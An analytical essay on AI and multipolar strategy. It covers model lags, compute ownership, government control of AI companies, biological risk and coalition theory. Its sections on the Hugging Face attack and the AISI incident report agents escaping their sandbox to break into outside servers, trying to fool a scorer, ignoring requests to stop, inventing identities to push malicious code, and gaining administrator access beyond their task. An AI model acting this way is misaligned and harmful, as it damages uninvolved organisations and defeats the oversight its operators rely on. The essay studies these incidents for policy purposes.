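A power can also stop being a leading power if it loses access to chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, delayed its releases because it had fewer advanced chips. Chinese developers had been renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. DeepSeek is trying to move to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. A developer short of chips keeps the models it already has but falls behind as its rivals improve, which couldn't have happened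 to a nuclear power so quickly.

### How far behind are the published models?

The importance of copying depends on how old the best published models are. Recent estimates range from three to seven months.

| Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
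| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The general figures come from Epoch AI, which puts the gap at 8 points on its Capabilities Index, and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the October result on cyber capability.

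The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in websites or breaking weak encryption, and on simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. On one 32-step attack against a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between open-weight and frontier models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

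The gap may since have widened. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the newer Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at attacking software. Tom's Hardware suggests that the overall Chinese lag could reach nine months if the restrictions on chips and distillation hold. That is a projection from press reports, and Raschka's shorter figure for the lag, published soon afterwards, does not support it for general capability.

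If capability doubles every four months, a country that relies on copying would have half the leader's capability at a lag of four months and about 30% at seven, but it could still do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's code before sending the update to users, so an attacker had a short period to study the fixes and exploit the flaws. A model weaker than the best could do this if it was good enough to finish within that period.

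Such models are also cheap to run. In the British tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Anthropic models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Once a model is published, its developer can't recall it or see what users do with it, and users can remove its safeguards and pass on copies.

A state that copies open-weight models depends on companies continuing to publish them, and at present those companies are mostly Chinese. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice the lag of the best Chinese one. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing, countries that rely on their models would keep the versions they had but would soon fall further behind. They would be in roughly the same position as Britain during the Cold War, which had a real nuclear capability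 but depended on a foreign supplier.

### Who owns the chips?

Compute is much more concentrated than access to published models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google held about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that most of its chips are its own design.

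The owners are often not the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. These are Epoch AI's median estimates of what the leading American developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
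| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that nobody outside the companies can be sure which of the top two was ahead. Figures for China are rougher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips as their owner's, so its total for Chinese companies misses some of the computing power they use. It also counts chips by their owner's nationality, so chips in the data centres that American companies often build abroad count as American. A government that hosts one of these data centres could in principle seize it, but would then need spare parts and expert staff.

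Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. The owners of that compute could therefore move much of it to a new or existing developer without waiting for new chips. This makes the ranking of American companies less stable, but it doesn't much help a foreign state that the owners or Washington don't want to supply.

### Companies that hold the weapons

Private companies built missiles and submarines during the Cold War, and contractors ran the American weapons laboratories, but the government owned the warheads and decided where they went. AI companies own their models and choose when to release them, pause work on them or sell access to foreign customers. After an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal, OpenAI dealt directly with Australian ministers, who treated the company, rather than the US government, as responsible.

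A company would be a power in its own right if it could refuse its home government on something important and keep operating. Events in 2026 suggest that American AI companies can't, at least when the US government is determined.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend all foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the company's statement, the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after negotiations.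 *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

This is strong evidence that the government had the final say, since the company had a commercial reason to resist but gave in the same day. Because its models run on rented chips in American data centres, the company couldn't have escaped by moving its headquarters. Still, the government did not take the models or run them itself, and it ended up negotiating the terms of their return.

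A discovery made public in December 2026 shows that AI companies can acquire important capabilities before any government does. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments have treated codebreaking as a state secret for centuries, but these two companies made an advance in it while testing their products. They say they promptly told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods. The companies and the White House say there is no immediate threat to the public, and newer encryption standards do not share the flaw.

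The companies acted as American institutions and reported to Washington first. Other governments apparently had to wait for the announcement. Those that use the vulnerable encryption now have to consider that two foreign companies and one foreign government know more about it than they do. A rival won't be much reassured that private companies hold the knowledge, particularly since the order to Anthropic has shown how quickly Washington can impose its will.

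The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the opposite impression, of companies that regulate themselves. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls it a light regulatory approach. The companies promised four layers of supervision:

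- Internal controls are to monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team is to check that the controls work and to fix any problems.
- An outside auditor is to assess the same controls independently.
- A committee of independent board members is to review the audits and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators have questioned how strict or clear the controls are. The government has since added deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal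 controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

Washington may have asked only for promises on one page because it lacks the power to do more or because it does not want to. The order to Anthropic three months earlier suggests that it has the power but does not want to do more. So does an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, which Baker Botts expects to compel executives to testify. The companies' freedom therefore looks like a policy that Washington can change. The four layers also do not address what the companies may build for the American armed forces, the question that would matter most to Beijing or Moscow.

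Less is known about the Chinese developers. The chips that Epoch AI attributes to China belong to companies, not necessarily to the state, and companies formally decide whether to publish their models' weights. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Beijing approves those decisions in advance, or what would happen to a company that refused an order.

### What additional players do

The number of these actors that count as powers matters because complexity grows faster than their number. With *n* actors there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 possible triangles. If every actor watches every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) assessments. If, as before, nobody is near a breakthrough and each assessment has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding one, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.9^(*n*(*n* − 1)).

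| Players | Pairs | Triangles | Assessments | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 47% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 88% |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 56 | 99.7% |

Three players face a 47% risk when each assessment has a 10% false-alarm rate. To keep the risk at that level, the rate would have to fall to about 3% with five players and about 1% with eight.

Diplomacy also becomes harder to follow. If each pair of powers is either friendly or hostile, three powers can be arranged in eight ways and five in 1,024. In 1971 Kissinger had to consider how Moscow would see an opening to China. With five powers, a change in any one relationship affects three triangles at once, each with a different third power.

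The table assumes that every player is independent, but alliances would make the situation much simpler. If three of the five players were allies who trusted one another and shared a single assessment of each outsider, the number of assessments would fall from 20 to 10. If the two outsiders could also treat the alliance as a single player, it would fall to 6, as in a triangle. The errors may not be independent either. Governments watching the same chip purchases would often be wrong together, so fewer rounds would have a false alarm, but in those that did, several governments would panic at the same time.

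Companies complicate the count even if none of them is a power. Suppose that only the United States and China matter, and that Beijing watches the five American developers in the table of compute while Washington watches Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu and DeepSeek. Diplomacy would involve only two governments, but their intelligence agencies would have eight developers to assess for a possible breakthrough. The chance of a false alarm would be 57%, compared with 19% if each government had a single project to watch.

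A government could reduce that number by merging its country's projects, or by supervising them closely enough to vouch for them. The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would do something similar by bringing companies and states under common rules. Merging the American projects might make them easier to watch, but Beijing could see the merger as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Perhaps only two powers, or one

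Many analysts would count two powers rather than five or eight. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models in one widely used database. The database covers notable models and not every national effort, but it is hard to think of a third country it could have missed. CNAS builds its whole analysis on two contenders and treats other countries mainly as allies or customers. On this view, states that copy published models resemble Cold War Britain more than Cold War China, because the two leaders do not need to take them into account when dealing with each other.

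That is probably right about training frontier models, but it is less convincing about the ability to do harm, which the Firefox attacks suggest is spreading to anyone with a modest budget. A middle power with a six-month-old model and good hackers might not count as a power in this sense, but the two leaders would still have to treat it as a possible suspect after any attack.

The view that only one power will remain relies on the American lead in AI. Barnett and Scher describe a US National Project, in which the American government would race to build advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide. They think the project would be unacceptably dangerous, partly because it could start a war or produce AI that nobody could control. They say it could succeed only if, among other things, the United States kept its lead, stopped the technology from spreading, and turned better AI into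 a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The nuclear record suggests that an American lead in AI would not by itself stop China from counting as a power. If China lagged by nine months and AI capability doubled every four months, the United States would have nearly five times China's capability. In 1970 the United States had about 520 times as many warheads as China, yet Nixon visited Beijing within two years. China's small arsenal helped make it a corner of the strategic triangle despite that gap, and its arsenal is now much larger.

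Rivals may also keep treating a country as a power after its AI falls behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or even winning. She asked several of them how large a lead the United States would need to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She blames lingering anxiety from DeepSeek's surprise in 2025 and a habit of mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. If she is right, American officials would still treat China as a rival power even if its models fell much further behind.

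## Could armed groups or AI systems act as independent players?

Every threat in the strategic triangle was directed at a government. In a world with advanced AI, some serious attacks might come from a few people, or from AI systems doing things that nobody told them to do. To be players, these groups or systems would need more than the ability to cause harm. Others would also have to be able to threaten them or bargain with them. An epidemic can kill more people than a war, but it is not a player because nobody can do either with it.

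### What deterrence requires of its target

A threat can change a target's behaviour only under certain conditions:

- The threatener knows whom to address and can get a message to them.
- The target values something that the threatener can damage or take away.
- The target understands which action would bring punishment.
- The target controls its own conduct well enough to hold back.

The target must also expect to escape punishment if it complies. Thomas Schelling gave the example in 1966 of a person who threatens to shoot an opponent if he takes one more step. The threat works only if the opponent believes he won't be shot if he stops.

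| Requirement | State | Terrorist group | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can address it | Yes | Sometimes, through its leaders or a host country | Yes | A message may reach some copies and not others |
| It values something they can threaten | Territory, people, its leaders' survival | Territory and members, or perhaps very little | Money, staff, permission to operate | Unclear, perhaps only success at its task |
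| It understands the threat | Usually | Usually | Usually | It may take the threat for part of a test |
| It controls its own conduct | Mostly | Leaders may not control every cell | Mostly, but not always its AI systems | Unreliably, especially when many copies act together |

Armed groups vary the most in how much they have to lose. Hezbollah, which ran much of southern Lebanon, had a great deal to lose after its 2006 war with Israel, and the border stayed fairly quiet until October 2023. In 2001 al-Qaeda had little that the United States could usefully threaten, so Washington threatened the group's hosts, the Taliban government, which lost power after refusing to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. A government has almost no way to deter an unknown attacker who acts alone and expects to die.

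### Fearon's fear of small groups

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon expects AI to leave nuclear deterrence between states largely intact. He worries more that AI will enable individuals, small groups, and groups with unclear links to a state to get weapons of mass destruction. He is most concerned about biological and chemical weapons, but he thinks AI might also make radiological or even nuclear weapons easier to get.

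Two states with biological weapons can deter each other and negotiate limits, and each has to worry about infecting its own people. None of this restrains someone who wants a pandemic. If AI let anyone make and release a deadly, contagious pathogen, Fearon thinks it is obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Even if only one person in a hundred million wanted to, there would be 80 such people.

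He also predicts "mass subversion", in which small groups use AI to run influence campaigns that spread distrust. People who don't trust each other have trouble acting together, including against the dangers of AI. Social media have already had some of this effect without much help from AI. He expects AI to increase division, and thinks it fanciful that it could persuade a large majority to support whatever its owner wanted.

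The United States and China might cooperate against AI-assisted terrorism, as the superpowers did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But biology has so many beneficial uses that a ban would sacrifice major benefits and be hard to monitor. Fearon sees even less chance of an agreement on propaganda.

He says his judgement that small groups are the greater danger is a guess. Some recent evidence points towards states. According to a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026, summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr, suspicious requests about pathogens to Anthropic's models appeared to come from foreign state laboratories. Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who might have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. In the same analysis, Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist, called the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited.

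### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

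Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group got further, though, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be zero.

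The trial is stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A weapon also requires steps the trial left out: obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and spreading the agent. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that someone with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. She concludes that help with a few steps would leave the odds very low. If AI made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, however, the overall chance would rise to about 8%. The trial offers little sign that gains multiply in this way. Its estimate of the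 increase in success was about 1.3 times for the three core tasks together, no higher than for a single task.

History supports her caution. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, property and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that such attacks are rare partly because few people have both the desire and the skills to carry them out. AI could increase that number by giving the skills to people who already have the desire.

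AI helped beginners much more when they worked on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On one difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored at least 55%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices apparently got only about half of what the models could offer.

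The laboratory result may not hold for long. Joe Torres, who co-led the trial, told the newspaper that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The non-profit SecureBio and RAND later reread the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent bad advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The participants mostly used models from before August 2025, and newer ones may give better advice, even if their users are no more skilled at lab work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

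### The attack on Hugging Face

The trial measured what people can do with AI's help. An AI system acting without human direction is a separate danger, one that remains hypothetical in biology but not in computer attacks. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended each agent to work alone on its own problem, without internet access. Instead, many of the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research investigated. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700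 agents that joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, ran programs on dozens of them, took full control of one, and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July, nine days after the break-in. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board in late May. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that it had already done so.

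METR's researchers concluded that the agents' written reasoning and subsequent actions were mainly aimed at understanding how an automated scorer would mark their work. Some of the test problems were accidentally impossible. Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on the check for how answers were reached, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

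OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. Neither account suggests hostility towards the victim, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The outside investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts.

The agents' behaviour gives some idea of how such systems would respond to a threat. They could receive messages and acted on one another's posts. When one agent paused because it doubted it should attack an outside company, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But no agent could speak for all of them, and some ignored requests to stop. A threat to switch them off might have achieved little. Greenblatt (2026) describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs to gather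 information for the rest.

The AI systems did respond to one penalty, disqualification. They held back answers they already had to avoid it, so in a narrow sense an imaginary threat deterred them. The same threat also led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with their test. Anyone who threatens an AI system needs to consider what it might do to avoid the punishment, as well as whether it will obey.

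The UK AI Security Institute had a smaller incident later that month. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

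AISI stopped the exercise three days after the behaviour began, within about an hour of noticing it, and found no evidence of real harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the agents could not succeed within the rules. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

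### The same attack across a hostile border

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, and they could settle the matter between themselves. A settlement would probably have been harder to reach if the 700 agents had instead broken into a Russian missile design bureau during a crisis in the Baltic.

Moscow could demand nothing useful from the agents. It could ask OpenAI to stop the runs, return the data, hand over its records and lock the model away. It could also demand that Washington pay compensation, punish the company and guarantee that there would be no further attack.

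OpenAI could not have done any of this for the first nine days because it did not know its agents were involved. If Moscow had complained on 16 July, Washington might have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. When Washington corrected itself four days later, the original denial would have looked like a lie.

Evidence would be another problem. OpenAI gave the METR team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but limited what the team could publish. Neither OpenAI nor Washington would readily show Russian intelligence these transcripts, which describe how to break into computers. Moscow also could not check that OpenAI had locked away every copy of the model.

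Nuclear rivals have dealt with an accidental attack before. On 9 March 2022 India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake, which it admitted two days later and blamed on a technical malfunction. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India conducted its own and dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan had tracked the missile from India, and nobody had died. The danger was clearly over once the missile landed, whereas a government with hostile agents in its networks would not know whether the attack had ended.

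Threatening OpenAI beforehand might make it more careful, much as the risk of a lawsuit does. But OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, so Moscow could not punish it by closing the Russian market. Moscow would have to pressure Washington, which may have known less about the agents than OpenAI did.

### A failure of control or a new power?

A sceptic could reply that none of this made the agents a new power. They ran on their operators' machines, in tests with reduced safeguards, and people could stop them. OpenAI ended the runs and isolated the weights of the main model involved. Many of the agents had already gone quiet on 12 July because their runs had ended, and a power that lasts only as long as a test is weak. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, sets aside the possibility of AI starting wars by itself as unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term.

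The sceptics are right about the July agents, but their argument is less reassuring about later ones because it depends on operators noticing what their systems are doing. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters before it intervened. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

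Cold War governments also gave up some direct control over their weapons. By 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower had approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The Soviet Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, was a more elaborate solution to the same problem. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles.

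Neither arrangement created a new player, because each government had decided in advance which decision to hand over and under what conditions. An enemy could deter the system by deterring the government, and the officers in the bunker could also refuse. OpenAI had not authorised an attack on anyone, so its agents were more like a crew that had lost contact with its headquarters than like Perimeter.

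On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but it apparently never reached the submarine. The Soviet government would have understood the signals, but the crew did not know whether war had begun. They had a nuclear torpedo on board, and by some accounts the captain wanted to use it until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

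Governments responded to such dangers with technical limits as well as discipline. In 1962 the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks so that nobody could fire them without a code. Shutdown controls could do a similar job for AI, but an AI system, unlike a warhead, might find ways around them. If a government gave an AI system the job of the officers in Perimeter's bunker, the system would still be the state's instrument, but the July incidents suggest that it might not keep to the conditions its makers had set.

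### What would show that an AI system is a player?

The case for treating an AI system as a player in its own right would be much stronger if investigators found that it:

- kept running after its owner tried to shut it down, on computers that the owner did not control;
- obtained its own money or computing power, and could replace what it lost;
- pursued the same aims after its assigned task had ended;
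- changed its conduct in response to threats or offers, and kept its agreements.

The July agents met none of these criteria fully. They seized computing power, but the attack wound down as their runs ended. Some neglected their own tasks to help the group, though the group still aimed to pass the test. They divided up work and sometimes waited when another agent asked them to, but some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause.

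A system that met the first three tests but not the fourth would be independent, but governments could not deter it and would have to contain it, as they would an epidemic. A system that met all four could in principle take part in diplomacy if it also controlled its copies. Its words alone would prove little, because models learn from human writing and can produce a convincing promise on request. Governments would have to see it keep agreements even when it would gain by breaking them.

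A simpler experiment could help explain the July attack. OpenAI believes one cause was the agents' failure to give up on tasks they could not solve. Researchers could let agents declare a task impossible without losing marks, then see whether the unauthorised activity stopped. If it did, the test probably caused the agents' persistence. If it continued, investigators would have to look for aims that did not come from the test.

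## Could a power still gain by playing two rivals against each other?

In the early 1970s the United States won concessions from the Soviet Union and China partly because each feared that Washington would side with the other. Kissinger's rule was to keep Washington closer to both than they were to each other, so that it would always have more options than either.

An AI-armed power could follow this rule too, but it would gain only if its choice of side still affected the outcome. A large enough lead in AI might make that choice irrelevant.

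### What the United States gained

Soviet leaders had been putting off a meeting with Nixon when he announced on 15 July 1971 that he would visit China. Within a month they invited him to Moscow. An agreement on the status of Berlin followed in September, and SALT I in May 1972. Two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still received him.

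The opening to China probably sped up these agreements more than it caused them. The talks on Berlin and on missiles had begun well before July 1971, and Brezhnev had his own reasons for wanting better relations with the West.

Each communist power worried about collusion even when there was none. When Soviet officials asked the Americans in 1969 about a strike on China's nuclear sites, the Americans turned them away. Dittmer quotes the historian Coral Bell, who wrote that the Chinese government learned of both the approach and the refusal. This improved Washington's standing in Beijing, although Washington had only refused something it did not want. In 1973 Brezhnev repeatedly warned the Americans against a military agreement with China, though they had made none.

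The same fear could also work against Washington. In June 1973 the superpowers signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Brezhnev had first proposed that they promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other, which would have left both free to use them on anyone else. Kissinger spent about a year weakening the proposal and kept Beijing informed, but the Chinese disliked even the final version. In October 1975 Mao complained to Kissinger that the Americans were using China's shoulders to leap to Moscow.

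The biggest disappointment was Vietnam, where Nixon hoped that both communist powers would press Hanoi to settle. Instead, a month after his visit to Beijing, North Vietnam launched a major offensive with Soviet tanks, and in 1975 it won the war. Moscow and Beijing competed for American goodwill, but they also competed for influence in Hanoi, and neither wanted to give that up to the other.

### What the pivot needed

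The pivot's partners must be able to judge what its friendship is worth. China knew in 1969 that the Soviet Union was the more dangerous neighbour, because Soviet divisions were gathering on its border while American troops were starting to leave Vietnam. It also knew that the United States was strong enough to worry Moscow. Governments that cannot tell who leads in AI might turn to the wrong power for protection, or concede too much to get it.

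Changing sides also takes time. China and the United States needed almost three years to reach an understanding, and the Soviet Union did not become overwhelmingly stronger while they talked.

The third power also has to survive. In August 1969 Nixon told his National Security Council that the United States could not let China be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union. If Soviet forces had disarmed or broken up China, Moscow would have had no reason to fear a Chinese-American partnership, and Washington would have had little to bargain with.

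Finally, a government needs to know who its partner is and whether that partner can keep a promise. Nixon and Zhou Enlai exchanged messages through Pakistan's president, and each could commit his side. A government that promises restraint in AI may depend on companies it does not closely watch to keep that promise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says Washington and Beijing would each need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents before either could reliably warn the other.

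### Caplow's theory of threes

The American sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory in 1956 of which two members of a group of three will combine against the other. He assumed that:

- a stronger member can control a weaker one, and will try to;
- each member wants to control the others, and would rather control two than one;
- a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

Suppose three powers, A, B and C, have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. The table compares this with a case in which A's strength doubles while the others' strengths stay the same.

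| Coalition | Strengths 4, 3 and 2 | Strengths 8, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B against C | 7 to 2 | 11 to 2 |
| A and C against B | 6 to 3 | 10 to 3 |
| B and C against A | 5 to 4 | 5 to 8 |

If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two outweigh the third, so each needs a partner and fears being left out. B has no reason to join A, because it would gain control only over C, which it could already dominate, and would still be weaker than A. B therefore prefers C, while A would accept either partner. Caplow concluded that the winning coalition would consist of C, the weakest member, and either A or B.

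If A is the United States, B the Soviet Union and C China, this is roughly what happened. China was Moscow's ally in the 1950s and Washington's partner in the 1970s, and the superpowers never joined forces to attack it. Moscow also refused to discuss China's bomb with Bundy in 1963, which fits the theory. But in 1969 Soviet officials raised the idea of an attack and the Americans turned it down, whereas Caplow's theory predicts that the Soviet Union would be the reluctant one. A strength of 2 also overstates China's power in 1969.

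The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with 30 groups of three students. Players in their board game advanced in proportion to strengths the researchers assigned. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players combined in about two-thirds of games. When the strengths were 4, 2 and 1, the strongest player could beat the other two together, and about two-thirds of games produced no coalition.

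The students' preference in the first case was partly a mistake. If any two players can win together, the one with 4 is no more powerful than the one with 2. Later experiments suggested that the preference weakened as players came to understand this. Governments might make a similar mistake by overrating a technical ranking that does not change which coalitions can win.

When A's strength is 8, the ranking matters a great deal. C can still change sides, but B and C have a combined strength of only 5, so A does not need to compete with B for C's friendship. A may have more influence over both than before, but that influence comes from its own strength and no longer from their rivalry.

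In AI, B and C would probably keep improving too. If all three powers' capabilities double every *d* months, and B and C trail A by *L*_B and *L*_C months, the two followers together exceed the leader only if

2^(−*L*_B/*d*) + 2^(−*L*_C/*d*) > 1.

Two countries that trail the leader by the same amount of time can outweigh it together only if that lag is shorter than the time capability takes to double. When the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026, Donald Trump said that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If capability doubles every four months, two countries a year behind would each have an eighth of the leader's capability, or a quarter combined. If it doubles every two years, each would have 71%, and together they could outweigh the leader. Trump's figure is well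 above most measured estimates of China's lag, but even five or six months would be too long if capability doubled every four months.

### Do strengths add up?

The calculation depends on Caplow's assumption that strengths add, which is doubtful for AI. Two allies that each have a model do not together have one twice as good. To combine their strengths, they would have to train a model together on pooled chips or share their research. But copying a model could sometimes raise the pair's strength above the original sum. If B gave its model to C, C's strength might rise to 3, and the pair would have 6 instead of 5.

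A lead in AI may also matter less in war than on a benchmark. If each doubling of capability added only 10% to fighting power, two countries a year behind would each have about 75% of the leader's fighting power, and about 150% together. The choice of partner would then matter again.

Nuclear weapons cause a more serious problem for the theory. China's small arsenal would have added almost nothing to America's in 1970, but it helped to protect China whichever side it took. A leading power with a strength of 8 could not safely conquer a country with a strength of 2 that had a secure nuclear force, so the weaker country would survive as a possible partner for another power.

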